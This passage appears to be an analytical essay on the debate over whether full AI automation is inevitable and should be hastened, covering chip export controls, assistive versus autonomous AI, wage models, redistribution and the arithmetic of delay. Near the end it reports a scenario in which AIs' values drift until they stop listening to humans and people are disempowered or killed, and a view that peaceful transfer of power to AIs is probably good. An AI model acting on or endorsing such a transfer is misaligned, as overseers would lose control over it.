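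Human cloning raises the same issue. The founders set it aside because its benefits would come slowly, but another commenter thinks the advantage would be immense, since a country could raise millions of people with the genes of mathematicians such as John von Neumann. Genes alone wouldn't guarantee such talent. The size of the advantage also doesn't refute the founders, because their point was about speed. But the commenter adds that delaying superintelligent AI by a generation might be very useful, because people would know more about how to develop it well. The commenter also says the delay would matter less if AI were an ordinary technology that stayed under human control, since its early development would then have less influence on the final outcome.

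Keller makes the historical version of this argument in *Water Above the Ocean*. The different ways Britain's colonies became independent still matter today. India has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbors, while Canada and Australia are doing well. The United States left early and by war, and Keller credits its founders' priorities in the 1780s for its unusually strong protection of free speech. Keller thinks that speeding up AI leaves society less time to prepare and so increases every risk of the transition. But Keller says delay also causes deaths, for instance when unions hold up self-driving cars that would prevent fatal crashes. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if people use the extra time well enough to make up for what they lose by waiting.

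### Two tests from the AI industry

OpenAI provided a small test of restraint in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying it was worried about malicious uses such as generating misleading news articles or spam. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model in November 2019.

OpenAI held back its finished GPT-2 model because of the harm it might do, but this delayed the model's public release by only nine months. The company kept developing new models, and in 2020 it published GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

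The US government is attempting something closer to Britain's ban on machinery exports. In October 2022 it restricted the export of the most advanced AI chips, and of equipment for making them, to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the lab's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Even so, in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, a few months after o1 came out.

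Liang's remark suggests that governments can make it harder for a particular lab to develop its models, though R1 shows that the delay may be short. Chips are more like silk than encryption software, because very few companies can make the best ones and nobody can copy them over the internet. However, the United States is restricting a rival's access to chips while its own companies continue to build more powerful AI, as we would expect from Dafoe's mechanism. This doesn't show whether the same controls could work if the leading countries used them to restrain themselves.

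## Whether full automation must come and should be hastened

Dafoe's mechanism explains why firms and countries adopt machines that make them much stronger. But the founders' third claim depends on whether AI that replaces workers is much stronger than AI that assists them, and the mechanism doesn't establish that.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and colleagues expect assistive AI to lose out to full automation once AI can do whole jobs, because the human becomes the bottleneck. A firm that gives its workers AI tools has to hire another person whenever it wants to grow, while a rival can run more copies of the AI, charge less, and take the firm's customers.

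Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour and an AI that can do the same job costs $5. For $55 an hour, an employer could have either the worker and one copy of the AI, or eleven copies of the AI. The worker keeps the job only if the pair is worth more than the eleven copies. As AI gets cheaper, the employer can get more copies for the same money, so the worker has to add something that extra copies can't.

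Drago thinks assistive AI could stay competitive, partly because so few people can advance the field. Meta reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer by half to hire one researcher. Money alone doesn't reliably produce better AI, so these people have some power over which kind gets built. Drago also expects workers who fear for their jobs to pay for tools that keep them employed. These tools would have far more customers than products that automate companies, and individuals adopt new products faster than companies do, so developers would learn faster too. Assistive AI could then get cheaper with use, as solar panels did.

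The argument about talent works only if many researchers change course, since others would quickly replace one or two. It would also fail if AI took over the research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate with Erdil hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

The comparison with solar power has a different problem. Solar panels and coal plants are separate technologies, so panels could get cheaper while coal did not. But assistive and autonomous AI run on much the same models, and much of what developers learn from selling one will improve the other. Drago would therefore give people something a general model lacks, such as an AI trained on their own data that acts only for them. But if that AI eventually did all the work, its user would earn money as an owner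 and no longer as a worker.

To establish the third claim, the founders would have to show that in nearly every job, including those where customers prefer a human, people will stop adding enough value to cover their wages. Drago has less to prove, because assistive AI only has to keep enough people employed for long enough that they still have income and influence. Drago admits this might not work, and adds that Mechanize can't guarantee its own outcome either.

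### How far automation has come

The founders' main example is robots, which are still expensive. Even if robots can clean its rooms, a hotel won't buy them while human cleaners cost less. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings. Those tasks take up 34% of all working hours. But robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

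The founders could answer that advanced AI will make robots much cheaper to design and build. But AI is getting cheaper far faster than robots are. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If these trends continue, AI will be able to compete for office jobs long before robots can compete for most physical ones.

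One experiment did follow the sequence the founders predict. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts tried to make a robot dog do tasks such as fetching a beach ball. The team that could use the AI model Claude got more done, but Claude couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test in *Project Fetch* with a newer model working alone. It was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at everything the teams had managed, though it still struggled to move the ball precisely. The researchers had seen the same pattern in cybersecurity, where models first helped people, then needed people's help, and finally did most of the work themselves.

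Erdil argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that a job usually contains many such tasks. Travel agents spend most of their time on things other than the flight and hotel bookings people associate with them, so automating the bookings wouldn't automate the job.

Both sides can use this point. The founders could say that the remaining tasks are the human bottleneck they described, and that companies have a reason to automate those too. Drago could say that human judgment is still worth paying for. A sharp rise in output as companies removed people from the process would support the founders.

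In Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026, just over half of conversations on the Claude website were augmentation, in which the user was learning, refining a piece of work or getting feedback. Automation dominated among customers who connect Claude directly to their own software. This roughly matches the split Drago describes between individuals and businesses, although a business can automate a task without dismissing anyone. People also use AI for far fewer tasks than it could perform. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory perform 94% of tasks, but Claude's actual use covered only 33%.

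Patel reports that Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil had guessed 2045 for AI that could do everything a remote worker does, which is a lower bar if full automation includes physical work. Besiroglu's guess was somewhat earlier. Besiroglu also said that his views would change substantially if AI could finish an unfamiliar new video game, and Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027. Erdil's forecast is now earlier, but it still leaves more than a decade in which people could make other choices.

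### What would happen to wages

In January 2025, before the founders launched Mechanize, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) considered what would happen to wages once AI could substitute for people at every task. Barnett guessed that the chance of wages falling too low to keep a person alive was about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

The argument uses a standard model in which an economy's output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is labor, K is capital such as factories and railroads, A is the level of technology, and a and b are fractions. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, adding labor lowers the wage, and AI that can do any job would in effect add a huge amount of labor. More capital and better technology raise the wage.

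For illustration, let a be 0.6 and b be 0.3. If AI multiplies labor by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, they still fall, by 37%, because a and b add up to less than 1. That shortfall represents the scarcity of things like land that investment can't increase.

Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, as it did after the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, a growing population of AIs would compete with people for land and energy. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because workers would starve and labor would become scarce again. AIs may need less energy than a person to do the same work, so they could keep working at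 wages no human could live on. They might eventually bid up the price of land until people's wages no longer covered their food.

Many economists expect people to keep working even if AI is better at everything, because both sides gain when each specializes in the work that requires it to give up the least other output. Barnett accepts this principle, known as comparative advantage, but points out that it doesn't set a lower limit on wages.

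The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less alarming result. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Workers' share of total income shrinks toward zero, but the average wage ends up higher than before. Output eventually grows in proportion to computing power and labor, so no shortage of land lowers wages. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether land and energy will run short, which may not happen for a long time.

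Rising wages over the next few years would also be weak evidence that AI will augment workers rather than replace them. The economist Anton Korinek argues in *The economics of transformative AI* that wages will probably rise until automation passes some threshold and then suddenly collapse. Human labor is scarce and valuable while machines still need people for a few essential tasks.

### Who would get the wealth

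Two weeks after the essay, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accepted that wages would probably collapse under full automation but predicted that most people would be far richer. People would live on investments, rent and government payments. They compare this to the end of child labor, when machines made families rich enough to send their children to school. They also point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. In this comparison, AI would replace the migrants and everyone else would live like the citizens.

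Mechanize's founders calculate that if output grew tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. Governments in developed countries typically spend 15% to 35% of national income on social programs, much more than they did a century ago. The founders take this increase as proof that the rich can't prevent redistribution. They concede that people who own almost nothing might "perhaps even starve", but they consider the risk quite small for citizens of high-income democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

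Tax revenue wouldn't automatically rise in proportion, because, as Korinek notes, existing tax systems are designed for people who earn wages. Governments would have to collect much more from the owners of the machines, who would by then be very powerful.

Drago doubts that governments would keep sharing the wealth. Oil-dependent countries often have a "resource curse", in which rulers neglect their citizens because the state's money comes from oil rather than from the citizens' work. Drago treats Qatar as an exception, and says exceptions tend to occur where citizens can credibly threaten the state's power. Automated repression could remove that threat. A commenter on Kulveit's post thinks military power matters more than labor. For most of history rulers needed peasants' labor and treated them badly anyway, the commenter argues, and ordinary people gained power only when firearms made mass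 armies useful. Another commenter replied that small modern armies can already put down much larger uprisings, and that economic power and culture restrain them.

The founders' evidence comes from a century in which governments needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Social spending may have grown because countries got richer, or because people had bargaining power that full automation would take away, and the trend is consistent with both explanations. The resource curse is also uncertain evidence, because strong institutions might survive full automation. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely.

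In *Human Agency at Stake*, senyakk would rather change who owns the machines than rely on governments to redistribute the income. Senyakk thinks everyone would benefit from doing less unwanted work, so the post doesn't blame automation. But senyakk argues that any technology mainly serves its owners and investors, so if only a few people own the machines, automation will make workers redundant and the wealth will go to those few. Since people can still decide who benefits, senyakk wants humanity to take full ownership and control of the technology it produces, but doesn't explain how. Broad ownership would give people a stronger claim than welfare payments would, although Barnett warned that people might also lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

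### From "inevitable" to "hasten it"

The founders want to hasten full automation because they think its benefits will likely far exceed its downsides. But they are comparing a world with full automation to a world without it, and whether to hasten it depends on how getting it sooner compares with getting it later.

Suppose that bringing full automation forward by a year would save 30 million people who would otherwise die before new cures arrived, about half of all deaths in a year. Suppose also that the haste adds some risk of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. Hurrying then saves lives on average only if the added risk is below 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points.

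The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If specialized medical AI could deliver most of the cures without full automation, hurrying might save only 3 million people, and the acceptable risk would drop to 0.037 points. Counting years of life rather than lives would put the acceptable risk at about 0.09 points, if each person saved gained ten years and each person lost forty in an extinction. The calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who gives them much weight will accept far less risk. It also leaves out disasters that AI might prevent, which would favor haste, and the harm if people survived but permanently lost control.

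The most important question is whether an extra year would make AI safer. Barnett wrote in the discussion under Kulveit's post that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk of a violent AI takeover. If that is right, the risk added by hurrying is close to zero, and almost any benefit justifies it. Barnett added that even if a pause did help, the billions of lives that faster development could save would justify the risk. But at 30 million lives a year, a delay would have to last more than thirty years before a billion lives were lost. Few people who want to slow AI down for a year or two would have to accept a loss that large.

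*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can. This is an estimate of the total risk, including disasters that don't kill everyone. If half of that risk were extinction, a year of careful work in this illustration would need to remove only about one sixty-eighth of the extinction risk to be worth the wait. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. She also thinks that a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time.

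Erdil is less worried than Christiano, and gives a 10% to 20% chance that a feedback loop in AI research will produce extreme progress within three years. In the debate hosted by Patel, Erdil considered it too early to pause, which leaves open whether a pause could make sense later. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that civilization needs a plan, and that countries should avoid antagonizing China if they may need a global treaty. A plan or a treaty would be of little use if people's choices could not affect how AI turns out.

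Inevitability doesn't help the case for joining Mechanize, because the more replaceable an engineer is, the less good their work does, as well as the less harm. In the illustration, an engineer whose work brought full automation forward by one day would save about 82,000 lives, and the acceptable added risk would be 0.001 points. If somebody else would have done the same work just as soon, the engineer would save nobody and add no risk.

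### The dispute over motives and values

Drago thinks people adopt technocalvinism because it relieves them of blame, and compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". Drago also thinks Mechanize needs engineers to believe full automation is inevitable so that they will work there. Drago adds that Marx called the revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and that Calvin believed in predestination but preached constantly.

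Believing that something will happen is consistent with wanting it to happen sooner. Mechanize's founders don't ask anyone to excuse them, since they think full automation will be good. But they use inevitability to dismiss the choice between agents and assistive tools, and Drago's complaint is fair on that point.

Kulveit was harsher, calling the essay an example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and their minds supply justifications. One commenter called this a nasty personal attack. Another thought the founders had held similar views well before they started the company, which would make it less likely that they invented the argument to defend their business. The argument could still be sound even if they had invented it for that reason.

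Kulveit responded by quoting a comment Barnett had written about two years earlier, which described a future in which AI does nearly all the work and people retire and hand over power. The AIs' values then slowly drift until the AIs stop listening to humans, who end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad", but hoped people could use AI to foresee and avoid it. Kulveit complained that the 2025 essay left out this argument against inevitability.

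Barnett replied that the scenario was still the best guess at how things could go wrong, but that the old comment had used "disempowerment" carelessly. Barnett now distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AIs seize power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes. Barnett considers the first bad but unlikely, and the second probably good or at least neutral.

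Another commenter asked what would happen if AIs legally bought up farmland and people could no longer feed themselves. Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, but thought there would be so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. People could live on welfare, charity, family support or investments, or do jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human. Yet Barnett's own article on wages describes a very similar distant future, in which AIs make land too expensive for growing food without anyone having to break the law or use force.

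The old scenario also begins with a peaceful transfer of power and becomes dangerous only later, when the AIs' values have drifted and people can no longer take the power back. The founders' argument about automation might also suggest that competition forces every country to hand over power or fall behind. If so, it is hard to call the transfer voluntary.
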